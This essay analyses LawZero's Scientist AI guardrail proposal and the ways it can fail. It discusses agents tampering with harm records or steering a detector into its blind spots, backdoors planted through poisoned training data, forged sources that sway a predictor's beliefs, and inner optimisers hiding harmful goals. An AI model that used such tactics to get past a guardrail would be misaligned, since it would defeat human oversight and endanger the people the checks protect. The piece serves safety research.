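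If the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the harm theory, they are still 4 to 1 after 1,000 days of accurate entries. Suppose somebody then cuts the log's cable, a pipe bursts beside a worker, and the log shows no injury. If a burst like this injures the worker 98% of the time, the entry had a probability of only 2% under the harm theory, but practically 100% under the record theory, which accounts for the cut cable. The odds in favour of the harm theory therefore fall by a factor of 50, and a second failure of the same kind would lower them by another factor of 50.

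Now an agent proposes to cut the cable and then raise the pressure in a cracked pipe. The risk is 30% under the harm theory but zero under the record theory, because no injury will appear in the log.

| | Probability of the harm theory | Average risk | Highest risk in the credible set (α = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 80% | 24% | 30% |
| After one failure | 7% | 2.2% | 30% |
| After two failures | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0% |

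With a 5% threshold, a guardrail that uses the average would approve the plan after one failure, and a guardrail that uses the credible set would approve it after two. An agent might also cause such failures deliberately. Bengio and colleagues point out that if a harm detector is accurate except in some hard-to-reach conditions, an agent can try to bring about those conditions.

The proposed remedy is to prevent the first failure. The harm theory should count tampering with the records as harm, and α should be small enough to keep both theories in the credible set. As α approaches zero, the probability that both stay in the set for as long as the records are accurate approaches 1. In the example, cutting the cable would then have a harm probability of 100% under the harm theory, so the guardrail would block it.

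This works only for tampering that the guardrail can predict. A lightning strike on the log, or a clerk who forgets an entry, can count against the harm theory just as much as sabotage does, and blocking the agent's actions prevents neither. The remedy also requires uncorrupted initial data. Real accident records already contain omissions, so a system trained on them might give the harm theory little weight from the beginning.

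A better harm theory would treat the injury as a hidden fact and the log entry as fallible evidence of it. It would predict a blank entry when the cable is cut, so the blank wouldn't count against it. No observation could distinguish this theory from the record theory, but it would at least keep the weight the prior gave it relative to the record theory.

### Recording who said what

LawZero's design extends this idea to all its training data through epistemic contextualisation. In the 2026 LawZero paper, Bengio and colleagues require every record to be either a factual observation or a communication act, and never both. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven statement. A communication act states that a named source said something, with the venue and date. Most ordinary text is recorded as communication acts. For example,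 "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it is true that a certain person said it.

Suppose a manufacturer's brochure claims that a new coating prevents cracks in pipes, and an independent laboratory denies it. The data pipeline stores two communication acts, each recording what one source said. Both records are true, although the sources contradict each other. During training, the Explainer has to propose "the coating prevents cracks" as a hidden variable, and the Predictor estimates its probability.

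Suppose this probability starts at 50%. The manufacturer would make the claim with probability 95% if the coating works and 90% if it doesn't, so the brochure raises the estimate only to 51%. The laboratory would deny the claim with probability 20% if the coating works and 90% if it doesn't, so its denial lowers the estimate to 19%. If 100 websites then copied the brochure, a system that mistook them for independent sources as reliable as the manufacturer would raise the estimate to 98%. A system that recognized the copies from their dates and wording would keep the estimate at 19%.

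The Predictor gives a 19% probability that the coating works and a 91% probability that the manufacturer would say it works. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, which is closer to predicting what the manufacturer would say. LawZero argues that because the Predictor's data keep claims and facts apart, it has no incentive to imitate undesirable text.

Nobody supplies the reliability figures in this example, so the Predictor would have to learn them. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, hidden facts will usually be central to the best explanations of what people say, because one fact can explain reports by many authors in many contexts. This is plausible when somebody occasionally checks a claim by measurement, but less so when everyone repeats it and nobody checks, because a shared prejudice could explain the reports equally well.

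The paper sets requirements for contextualisation but gives no algorithm for it. The difficult part is deciding what to store as a fact. If the pipeline stored the brochure's claim as a fact, the exact posterior would give it a probability of 100%, because the posterior is conditional on the data. Every later denial, whether from one laboratory or a thousand, would then have to be a mistake. Even a direct measurement needs careful wording, because a broken gauge can make "the crack is 3 mm long" false while "the gauge displayed 3 mm" remains true.

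Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors, and suggest checking data quality and expressing more uncertainty. They also propose testing whether a Predictor distinguishes statements of fact from reports of what someone claimed. For example, a tester could ask about the same claim in both forms, or rephrase and translate a question to see whether the answer changes. In July 2026 they still listed empirical validation of contextualisation as future work.

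### True records that settle nothing

Accurate data can still be useless for choosing between theories. Requirement 3.16 of the LawZero paper therefore demands that the data be informative. Let D_n be the first n records, W the causal model and O everything that is potentially observable, including what follows from it by deduction. The requirement is that

I(D_n; W) → I(O; W) as n → ∞,

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the long run, the records must reveal as much about the causal model as all possible observations would.

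Suppose a pipe is equally likely to be sound or cracked, which is one bit of uncertainty, and an inspection would show which. If a sensor gives quiet readings 60% of the time on a sound pipe and 20% of the time on a cracked one, a single reading provides about 0.12 bits of information on average, and a long series provides nearly the whole bit. If the sensor is quiet equally often on both, even a million readings provide no information about the pipe's condition, and the data fail the requirement unless they also include inspections.

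How people select records also matters. If a plant deletes its sensor data after every burst, the remaining records will mostly show healthy pipes. Bengio and colleagues include variables that represent which statement enters the dataset at each step, so a theory can describe such a selection rule, but the system still has to infer the rule from the remaining records.

Even when the requirement holds, it is a weak guarantee for rare dangers. It describes a limit, so it doesn't specify how many records are enough. Mutual information is also an average under the prior, so improbable theories contribute little to it. If a theory has a prior of one in a million, the uncertainty about whether it is true is only about 0.00002 bits. A finite dataset could be within that amount of being fully informative without testing the theory at all, even if it is the one that predicts disaster.

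### Data written by an attacker

The LawZero argument also assumes that nobody has selected the data to make the posterior itself cause a particular effect when people use it. Bengio and colleagues think this would be difficult, especially with contextualised data, but they exclude such attacks from their analysis.

Very few training documents can be enough to plant a harmful behaviour in an ordinary language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the smaller models received half or twice as much.

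The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after the trigger. Here, the intended behaviour was producing gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 indicated noticeable gibberish, and with 250 or more documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The larger models' extra clean text did not dilute the attack, although the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest one. Souly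 and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of a common training dataset by editing Wikipedia, which is some 1,700 times the share that was enough for the largest model.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably miss the backdoor.

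The study covers only a few simple backdoors and doesn't test whether those planted in the first stage of training survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this effect.

A system that computed exact posteriors could show the same insensitivity to clean data. Suppose a theory needs an extra clause of 1,000 bits to describe what follows the trigger, and each poisoned document is 2¹⁰ times as probable with the clause as without it. A hundred poisoned documents then make up for the clause's lower prior. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they are equally probable with or without the clause, and adding billions of them doesn't change how many poisoned documents are needed.

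The models in the study were ordinary language models that learned to continue text, so they continued the phrase with gibberish. A Predictor that worked as intended would learn, correctly, that certain documents contain gibberish after that phrase, but this would give it no reason to answer questions differently.

An attacker would do better to target the Predictor's beliefs. Suppose the Predictor initially gives a 0.1% probability to the claim that a dangerous valve is safe, and the attacker publishes 250 web pages repeating the claim. If each page is 1.05 times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, a Predictor that treats the pages as independent multiplies the odds by about 200,000 and ends up more than 99% sure that the valve is safe. If it considers that one person may have written all the pages, and that explanation fits far better, the probability stays near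 0.1%. Contextualisation makes this better answer possible, but the Predictor must include a hoax among its hypotheses, and an attacker can forge names and dates to disguise it.

Bengio and colleagues claim only partial protection and do not rule out attacks on the contextualisation step. These attacks could be the most efficient, because a single document whose claim the pipeline wrongly records as fact could do more damage than 250 whose claims it records as claims. The Predictor is also a neural network, so poisoned data might lead it to learn a shortcut that is absent from the exact posterior, such as reporting a low risk whenever a trigger appears. The results of Souly and colleagues are a reason to test for this, but they can't show how a network trained with LawZero's objective would respond.

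### What the word "harm" covers

Even if every record is genuine, the words people use to define harm may have several readings. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the Predictor to have what they call semantic coverage, which means it must not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data logically rule it out.

Suppose harm is defined as "a worker is injured", and an agent proposes to vent some gas. The risk is 0.1% if only sudden injuries count, and 20% if lung damage from fumes counts too. If the first reading has a 90% probability and the second 10%, the average risk is 2.1%. LawZero's guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without the proposed step. If the risk without venting is 0.1% on either reading, venting multiplies the odds by about 21, so a strict guardrail would block it.

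But if the broader reading has a probability of only 0.1%, venting raises the odds by just 20%, and the guardrail may allow it. Considering a reading therefore doesn't ensure that it affects the decision. A guardrail that used the highest risk under any reading would still report 20%, but it would also have to account for every other reading with a probability of 0.1%, and under some of those almost anything might count as harm.

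Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that holds up when a system optimises against it would arguably solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They expect an imperfect definition to be enough because their design uses it only in the guardrail and in the analysis of the system. This exposes the definition to less optimisation, but an agent whose proposals the guardrail checks may still look for harmful actions that the definition misses.

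### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A network might represent the danger internally and still give a reassuring answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out this problem in a 2021 report and called it eliciting latent knowledge. They asked how to make a model's answers reflect what it has learned internally, when its training data may cover only part of that knowledge.

Suppose a network can infer that a worker is lying injured behind a closed door. When asked whether anyone is injured, it could report the worker's condition or predict what an inspector would write. The two answers match whenever the inspector is right, so correctly labelled examples can't show which one the network has learned to give. This is the same problem as with the injury log, but here it concerns what the network's answers mean.

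Bengio and colleagues reply that their system has to express its hidden variables as natural-language statements, which people can read and query. The Explainer has to name the statements a prediction relies on, and training adjusts their probabilities according to how well they help explain the data. If a plausible-sounding explanation doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and the training objective penalises that.

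They acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because the network may hold information that it can't put into words. Consistency is also a limited test. If the network always interpreted "the worker is injured" as "an inspector would report an injury", its answers could agree across paraphrases and translations and still be wrong about the closed room. The design does include a separate statement for the inspector's report, so the network would have to treat two different statements as equivalent. Cases in which an inspector was wrong and somebody later established the truth would help to separate the two statements, so such cases are worth collecting.

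### More computation on bad data

Bringing a network closer to the exact posterior can make its risk estimates worse if the data are bad. Suppose the sensor on a cracked pipe is stuck and gives 20 quiet readings in a row. A partly trained network reacts too weakly to the readings and still gives the cracked-pipe theory a probability of 4%. This is above the plausibility line of 1%, so the guardrail reports the correct risk of 30%. Further training brings the network close to the exact posterior, which gives the theory less than one chance in 10 billion. The reported risk then falls to 0.1%, 300 times too low.

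More computation helps if one of the theories describes the fault. Suppose the set also includes a stuck sensor, with a prior of 0.1%, and the priors for the pipe are still 60% sound, 30% worn and 10% cracked. A stuck sensor is certain to give 20 quiet readings, whereas a working sensor on a sound pipe does so about once in 27,000 times. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.001 for the stuck sensor and about 0.00002 for a working sensor on a sound pipe, so the probability that the sensor is stuck rises to about 98%. Readings from a stuck sensor carry no information about the pipe, so the probability of a crack returns almost to its prior of 10%. An exact calculation then gives a bound of 30% again, and a network that hasn't yet found the stuck-sensor theory would improve with more training.

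But suppose the faulty sensor gives quiet readings at random 60% of the time, just as a working sensor does on a sound pipe. A theory that describes this fault then predicts the readings no better than the theory that the sensor works and the pipe is sound. A faulty sensor on a cracked pipe has a prior of 0.1% × 10%, or 0.01%, against about 60% for a working sensor on a sound pipe. The readings leave this ratio unchanged and practically rule out worn and cracked pipes with working sensors, so the probability of a faulty sensor on a cracked pipe ends up at about 0.02%. The guardrail then reports a risk of 0.1% however long the computation runs. An attacker who could write the readings would have good reason to imitate a sound pipe in this way.

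## Can training be shown unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor?

Even with working sensors and the true theory in the set, a guardrail depends on which network training produces. The bounds above either use exact posteriors or assume the network approximates them closely. But two networks can be equally inaccurate overall and differ greatly in how dangerous they are. One might be wrong about copper prices, while the other understates the risk of every pressure increase. A capable network might also understate risks selectively, in a way that serves a goal nobody gave it.

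In a 2026 LawZero paper, Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They trace the danger to the usual way of training AI systems. A language model first learns to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward it for answers that people like. Either step can teach it to pursue goals that its developers never specified, which Bengio and colleagues call implicit agency. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of LawZero's project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to act on the world. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence and limit the other two. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if developers can build honesty into an AI system, they can get safety from it.

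### Training that ignores consequences

Suppose a bank's depositors read a system's forecast of whether the bank will fail. If the system publishes a 5% chance of failure, they leave their money in, and the bank fails with probability 5%. If it publishes 99.9%, they rush to withdraw, and the bank fails with probability 99.9%, so either forecast is correct once published.

The average logarithmic loss (lower is better) is about 0.20 for the 5% forecast but 0.008 for the 99.9% forecast, because a bank run makes the outcome almost certain. If developers trained the system on the outcomes of its own published forecasts, they would in effect reward it for starting bank runs, even though they had asked only for accuracy.

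Consequence-invariant training removes this reward. Under Requirement 3.36 of the paper, nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on future outcomes, as well as comparing saved versions of the network and keeping the one that made the fewest errors after release. The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. If the bank fails after a forecast, the developers may add that fact to the dataset for a later run, as an ordinary observation.

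The predictor still learns about consequences by answering questions such as "How likely is failure if the system publishes 5%?" For the bank, the correct answer is 5% if the system publishes 5% and 99.9% if it publishes 99.9%, and training doesn't favour either forecast. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the predictor, chooses which one to publish, using code that people can read. That choice still affects whether the bank survives, but it has to follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful of two self-consistent forecasts.

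The requirement that a predictor not be selected by the consequences of its forecasts is clear for a single training run but harder for a company to follow over several years. If managers drop a model because customers disliked its forecasts, or base the next design on the version that sold best, they are selecting predictors by their consequences. Bengio and colleagues say that deployment outcomes shouldn't shape the selection of future predictors, but a commercial developer would struggle to ignore those outcomes completely.

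The paper also defines consequence-invariance mathematically, using rearrangements of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if applying any such rearrangement to its questions never changes its answers. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its rearranged copy alike. The exact posterior is a consequence-invariant predictor because it depends only on the prior and the fixed data.

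In one example in the paper, a counter moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could steer the counter towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right, and no test of accuracy would reveal this. Swapping left and right is an allowed rearrangement here, so an invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at +5 must forecast 25% at −5. The steering predictor forecasts 75% at both, so it is not invariant.

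The protection doesn't cover every case. A predictor that steers the counter to 0 passes because 0 is its own mirror image, and a bank failure has no obvious mirror image. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist and can be expressed as questions, but they don't analyse how many do. They concede that the property is hard to test from a network's answers. They suggest a training method that stops errors about the future from changing beliefs about the past, but haven't shown that the method satisfies the mathematical definition.

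### What makes a predictor dangerous

LawZero's guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least α. (Here α is the guardrail's threshold, not the plausibility parameter of the credible set.) A predictor is dangerous if its use as a whole, behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of harm by more than a limit called A_safe, compared with a system that never answers anything. The log-odds in this comparison come from the exact posterior, not from the predictor's own estimates.

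Suppose the harm has a probability of 0.1% if the system never answers, and the developers are willing to let the odds of harm double. A_safe is then ln 2, or 0.69. A predictor that raises the probability to 0.15% is acceptable, while one that raises it to 0.5% is dangerous because it increases the log-odds by 1.6, which is more than A_safe.

This definition doesn't depend on the predictor's motives, which is sensible because nobody can observe them. A network counts as dangerous whether it is scheming, has learned a bad shortcut or has missed a theory.

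However, the safety argument applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. The paper's examples include an AI system escaping human oversight and somebody accumulating too much money, computing power or political influence. But one wrong answer is enough to cause a burst pipe. If 1% of networks would give that answer, then 1% are dangerous, and the argument from coordination doesn't show that they are rarer.

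### The theorem

The training loss, J, is zero if the predictor gives the exact posterior for every question and positive otherwise. A loss band is the set of predictors whose loss falls within a narrow range, such as 0.30 to 0.31. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, though they may be wrong about different things.

Training starts from random weights, so each kind of predictor has some probability ν₀ before the first step and ν_t after t steps. Let A be the set of dangerous predictors and B a range of loss values.

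- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialisation, or the maximum of ν₀(A | B) over all bands.
- **C_bad** limits how much training can raise that share. For every band and every training step, ν_t(A | B) ≤ C_bad × ν₀(A | B).

Requirement 5.23 is that some finite C_bad exists. The probability of a dangerous predictor after t steps is the sum, over all bands, of the probability of ending up in the band times the dangerous share there:

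ν_t(A) = Σ ν_t(B) × ν_t(A | B) ≤ Σ ν_t(B) × C_bad × ν₀(A | B) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ ν_t(B).

The probabilities ν_t(B) add up to 1, which leaves Theorem 5.26:

ν_t(A) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Loss band | Dangerous share at initialisation | Dangerous share after training | Share of training runs in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 90% |
| Middle | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁸ | 9% |
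| High | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1% |

R_shell is 10⁻¹². The largest increase is a factor of a million, in the low band, so C_bad is 10⁶ and the bound is 10⁻⁶. The actual probability is slightly lower, about 9 × 10⁻⁷. If C_bad were 10¹², the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

The proof is correct, but it uses neither Bayes' rule nor consequence-invariant training. It would apply equally to a network trained by reinforcement learning to deceive people, although C_bad would presumably be enormous in that case. The theorem only bounds the final share of dangerous predictors by the initial share times the largest increase. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is algebraic once Requirement 5.23 is granted. Nobody has measured the initial share or the largest increase, and the paper acknowledges that neither can be calculated directly in practice. A stricter A_safe doesn't help,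 since it makes more predictors count as dangerous and may raise R_shell.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, describes a mathematical argument that the chance of training a dangerous system is "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. That description is accurate only if the conditions include that C_bad × R_shell is small, which assumes most of what one would want proved.

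### Are dangerous predictors rare to begin with?

The argument for a small R_shell is that a complicated harm requires a very specific set of mistakes. Suppose a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. If this takes 100 wrongly approved replies per user, the predictor has to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that would make them all is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

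Bengio and colleagues call this figure an illustration and point out that their theorem doesn't assume independence. The assumption matters a lot, though, because a network answers similar questions with the same internal machinery. If one network in a million ignores psychological harm that builds up slowly, that defect alone can cause all 10,000 mistakes, in which case the dangerous share is at least 10⁻⁶.

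A missing mode also leads to coordinated mistakes without any plan. A network that has missed the cracked-pipe theory will understate the risk of every pressure increase, and its answers will be consistent with one another.

Untrained networks also pose a difficulty, because R_shell is the highest share of dangerous networks in any band, including the bands where training starts. The guardrail compares the risk with and without a reply. An untrained network that gives about 50% for everything gives almost the same risk in both cases, so a guardrail with α clearly above zero would approve nearly every reply. If the chatbot is harmful when unchecked, nearly all untrained networks are therefore dangerous, and R_shell is close to 1. The paper suggests that starting near 50% could make dangerous mistakes less likely, because they might require a low estimate of harm. This would be true if the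 guardrail limited the probability of harm itself, but LawZero's guardrail checks how much a reply changes that probability.

Appendix B of the paper has a version of the bound that avoids this problem for trained networks, because it treats each band separately and weights it by the share of training runs that end up there. In simplified notation, the dangerous share of a band after training is at most

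exp(K + K₀ + ln N − d × Ψ).

Here d is roughly the number of independent ways the predictors in the band can be wrong, which is extremely large because there are so many possible questions. Ψ measures how quickly dangerous predictors become rarer as d grows. N is the number of error patterns that would make the harm possible, K₀ allows for an initialisation that favours those patterns, and K allows for training that favours them. If d × Ψ is much larger than the other terms, dangerous predictors are extremely rare.

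The paper's simplest case, in which the errors in a band are spread evenly over all d directions, shows when this works. Suppose d is a million and 10,000 of those directions matter for the harm. On average, 1% of a predictor's squared error lies in those 10,000 directions. If a predictor is dangerous only when at least half its squared error lies there, the formula gives d × Ψ as about 807,000. If 2% is enough, d × Ψ is only about 1,960.

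Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln N to be at most on the order of the number of harmful directions, here 10,000. That is small compared with 807,000, but it more than cancels 1,960 and makes the bound uninformative. The argument therefore depends on how much of a predictor's total error is needed to cause the harm, which might be only a small fraction if the predictor makes many errors.

The paper requires training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, which should penalise errors on them more heavily. But it acknowledges that the exponent can become very small if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises.

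### Could training make them common?

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because the training objective does not reward causing harm. A dangerous predictor must also be accurate and coherent enough to stay in a low-loss band. Training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only if something that influences it, such as the gradients or curvature of the loss, happened to distinguish them from other predictors.

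This is a good reason to think that training won't search for harmful predictors, but a weaker reason to think that C_bad is small, because C_bad compares trained networks with random networks that have the same loss. Suppose that reaching a given loss band means answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. A network with random weights, whose answers are like coin flips, would manage this about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. A trained network gets there by gradual adjustment and may work quite differently inside. The dangerous share could be much higher or much lower among trained networks than among random networks with the same loss, and nobody can collect enough of those random networks to find out.

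Training may also favour dangerous networks without rewarding harm. A network that learns from its own samples tends to correct its false alarms before it finds the dangers it has missed, so it can go from overcautious to overconfident. The loss on the network's own samples, unlike the ideal loss J, does not count those missed dangers.

The difference between J and what developers can measure also matters for generalisation. Bengio and colleagues say that because the exact posterior is the target both in training and in use, the usual problem of generalising to new situations becomes one of minimising J. But J covers every possible question, and training can include only some of them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), which isn't about the LawZero paper, gives a simple example. If some condition E holds throughout training but not afterwards, the training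 is consistent both with a system that is always safe and with one that is "safe while E, dangerous otherwise". A predictor that understated only the risks of a technology nobody had asked about in training could likewise perform perfectly in training.

### Goals that arise inside the network

The paper mainly addresses the objection that training might produce an inner optimiser, a network that itself pursues a goal the training objective never rewarded. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019. Such a network might give accurate answers during training because doing so helps it reach deployment.

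Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter. An inner optimiser would either reveal its plan in the explanations the system has to give, or keep up a coordinated pattern of false answers about risk. In the second case, it is one of the dangerous predictors the theorem already covers. Trying to influence future data would not help the optimiser in the current run, because the dataset is fixed. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

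All this is true of the theorem, but not of the argument that R_shell is small, which counts patterns of errors. If a network has a harmful goal, one mechanism produces all 10,000 mistakes, so they don't have to occur together by coincidence. We need to know how often training produces such a mechanism, and we can't work that out from the number of mistakes it would cause.

Bengio made a similar argument from rarity in an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He argued that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of all predictors. The paper improves on this by comparing only predictors with similar loss and by separating the initial rarity of agentic ones from the effect of training. This makes it easier to see that the argument lacks evidence about either quantity.

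Developers can check that they haven't rewarded a predictor for the outcomes its predictions bring about, but this doesn't prove that the trained network is indifferent to those outcomes. A change in the paper's wording reflects this gap. In the text released on 2 July, Bengio and colleagues called the Predictor disinterested because it "has no stake" in which outcomes its predictions bring about. The revision of 14 July says that it "is given no stake".

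Even the exact posterior could favour a theory in which a hidden malicious agent explains the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that a posterior can describe such an agent without being one, as a detective can describe a murderer. If the theory were correct about the agent's plans, it would also predict the harm, and the guardrail would become more cautious. This argument is convincing when the theory gives the harm a high probability, but less so if the agent's plan depends on actions that the theory describes as harmless.

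### How one could test the claim

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to disprove their claim. Researchers would train many networks from different random starting weights, sort them by loss, and look for dangerous predictors in the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many dangerous predictors at initialisation would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Within a band, researchers could also test whether gradients, curvature or the optimiser's state predict which networks are dangerous. If they do, the information available during training could raise the share of dangerous networks.

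Failing to find dangerous predictors would show much less. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the probability is at most one in a million takes about 3 million independent training runs with no dangerous result. Supporting an R_shell of 10⁻¹² by sampling would take about 3 trillion random networks from every relevant loss band. Researchers would also need the exact posterior to tell which networks were dangerous, so for now they could run these tests only on toy problems. The paper acknowledges that experiments can refute the claim but can't certify it, and that certifying it would require structural arguments or a calibrated way of sampling from loss bands.

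### The simpler guarantee in the limit

Appendix A gives a fallback argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. It assumes that the predictor converges to the exact posterior, and that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total increase in the log-odds of harm within A_safe. Under these assumptions, a guardrail using the trained predictor becomes equally safe in the limit.

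This argument needs neither R_shell nor C_bad. But it applies only in the limit of training, which is never reached in practice, whereas Theorem 5.26 applies at every step. A network could be dangerous for years of training and still satisfy the limit. The argument also has a small technical gap when the exact increase for some answer equals α. The ideal guardrail withholds that answer, but a predictor whose estimates approach α from below always releases it. A safety margin would fix this.

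The theorem still depends partly on the assumption about the ideal guardrail. If even the exact posterior allowed too much harm, many predictors close to it probably would too, and R_shell could be near 1 in the lowest bands.

### What the theorem leaves out

In the theorem, danger is defined relative to the exact posterior, not the true risk. If a stuck sensor has skewed the posterior, a network that copies that posterior perfectly has zero loss and isn't dangerous by the paper's definition.

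Bengio and colleagues also exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and from deliberate misuse. For example, an honest predictor might tell a poisoner which of two recipes is more likely to work. They consider only a single predictor and leave open whether the guarantee holds when several interact. Two systems that each treat the other's forecasts as evidence could reinforce a mistake, even if each would be safe alone.

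The framework also assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice. This is reasonable for many questions, but not for a chatbot talking to someone in a crisis. The paper says such cases need a separate analysis of the threshold.

The theorem doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor, which is perhaps its most important exclusion. A system that only predicts may lose out commercially to one that can run experiments, call other programs and carry out plans. Bengio and colleagues respond that a scaffold around the predictor can do these things under explicit rules, while the predictor remains disinterested. The scaffold may also get proposals from an untrusted agent and use the predictor to check them. Building a safety case for such a system is future work.

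An earlier essay, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objected that the consequences of success hadn't been thought through and that the project would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. The 2026 paper explains how the predictor could avoid acquiring goals of its own. This is only a partial answer, because a disinterested predictor inside a powerful agent can still contribute to a bad outcome if the agent or its rules are bad.

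Good forecasts don't necessarily make an agent safer either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares three ways of combining predictions with an agent's decisions, using four language models in two environments. Constraining the agent with predictions raised one model's rate of safe behaviour by 5.8 percentage points but lowered its rate of completed tasks by 4.7 points. In a further test, only informing the agent of the predictions made it less safe with each of two different predictors. On one benchmark, predictions changed the agent's action in 88% to 95% of the cases counted but improved safety in at most 20%, though the two figures have different denominators. LawZero's Predictor was not among the systems tested, and better predictions might help more. The results suggest that developers need to test the predictor and agent together.

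Bengio appears to agree that the predictor isn't enough alone. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, treat it as one layer of a larger system. In their example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates whether the patch will repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Separate software controls, independent verifiers and checks of the environment provide further evidence before the system installs the patch, asks a person or takes a safer option. They also suggest a separate monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions and network activity through a one-way channel. The monitor never contacts the agent, because an agent that detects monitoring might change its behaviour.

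## What does a bound on each decision say about total risk?

A guardrail limits the risk of one action at a time, but a widely used AI system may take a billion actions a day. Whoever decides whether to release the system needs to know the probability that at least one of those actions causes harm.

### Adding up the risk

Let C be the highest harm probability at which the guardrail permits an action, T the number of actions, and δ the probability that the guardrail ever understates the risk. Harm can happen because the guardrail's bound fails, which has a probability of at most δ. It can also happen by bad luck while the bound holds. Each permitted action then has at most a probability C of causing harm, so T actions have at most a probability TC. Therefore

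total risk ≤ δ + TC.

The actions don't have to be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The system can also base each action on how earlier ones turned out, since C limits the risk given everything that has happened so far.

With a billion actions and C = 10⁻⁶, TC is 1,000. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't limit the risk at all. If every action carried that much risk, the system would cause about 1,000 harmful events on average. With C = 10⁻¹¹ and δ = 0.001, TC is 1% and the total bound is 1.1%.

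The sum includes δ only once because, in the bound that Bengio and colleagues proved for dependent observations, δ covers all times and all actions together. It includes C for each action taken because each one adds a new risk, even if the guardrail uses the true theory.

With a threshold of 10⁻¹¹, an action is permitted only if every theory in the credible set gives it a risk below one in 100 billion. This is so strict that the pipe controller could never raise the pressure, because even the sound-pipe theory gives a risk of 0.1%.

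A shared budget would be more flexible than a fixed threshold. The guardrail could add up its bounds for all the actions it has permitted, and refuse any action that would take the sum above a limit B. The total risk is then at most δ + B. With B = 1%, a billion routine actions with bounds of 10⁻¹² would use up 0.1 percentage points, leaving enough for 900 riskier actions with bounds of 10⁻⁵.

A limit on how much risk each action adds doesn't by itself limit the total risk. The guardrail in LawZero's 2026 design withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much. A thousand answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.001 could together raise them by 1, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7.

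Several guardrails may also each have their own δ. Suppose 100 companies run guardrails that learn from separate data, and each guardrail has a 0.1% chance of ever understating the risk. If these failures are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one guardrail fails. If all the companies share one guardrail and its data, the chance of a failure is only 0.1%, but a failure affects all of them at once.

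### When an agent searches for actions that pass

The sum holds however the agent chooses its actions, provided the guardrail calculates its bound exactly. A neural network approximates the bound, and its developers may know only its average error rate.

Suppose the network wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, and an agent's search comes across 10,000 harmful actions. If the errors are independent, the chance that the network approves at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 harmful actions the chance would be about 10%, and with 100,000 it would be over 99.99%.

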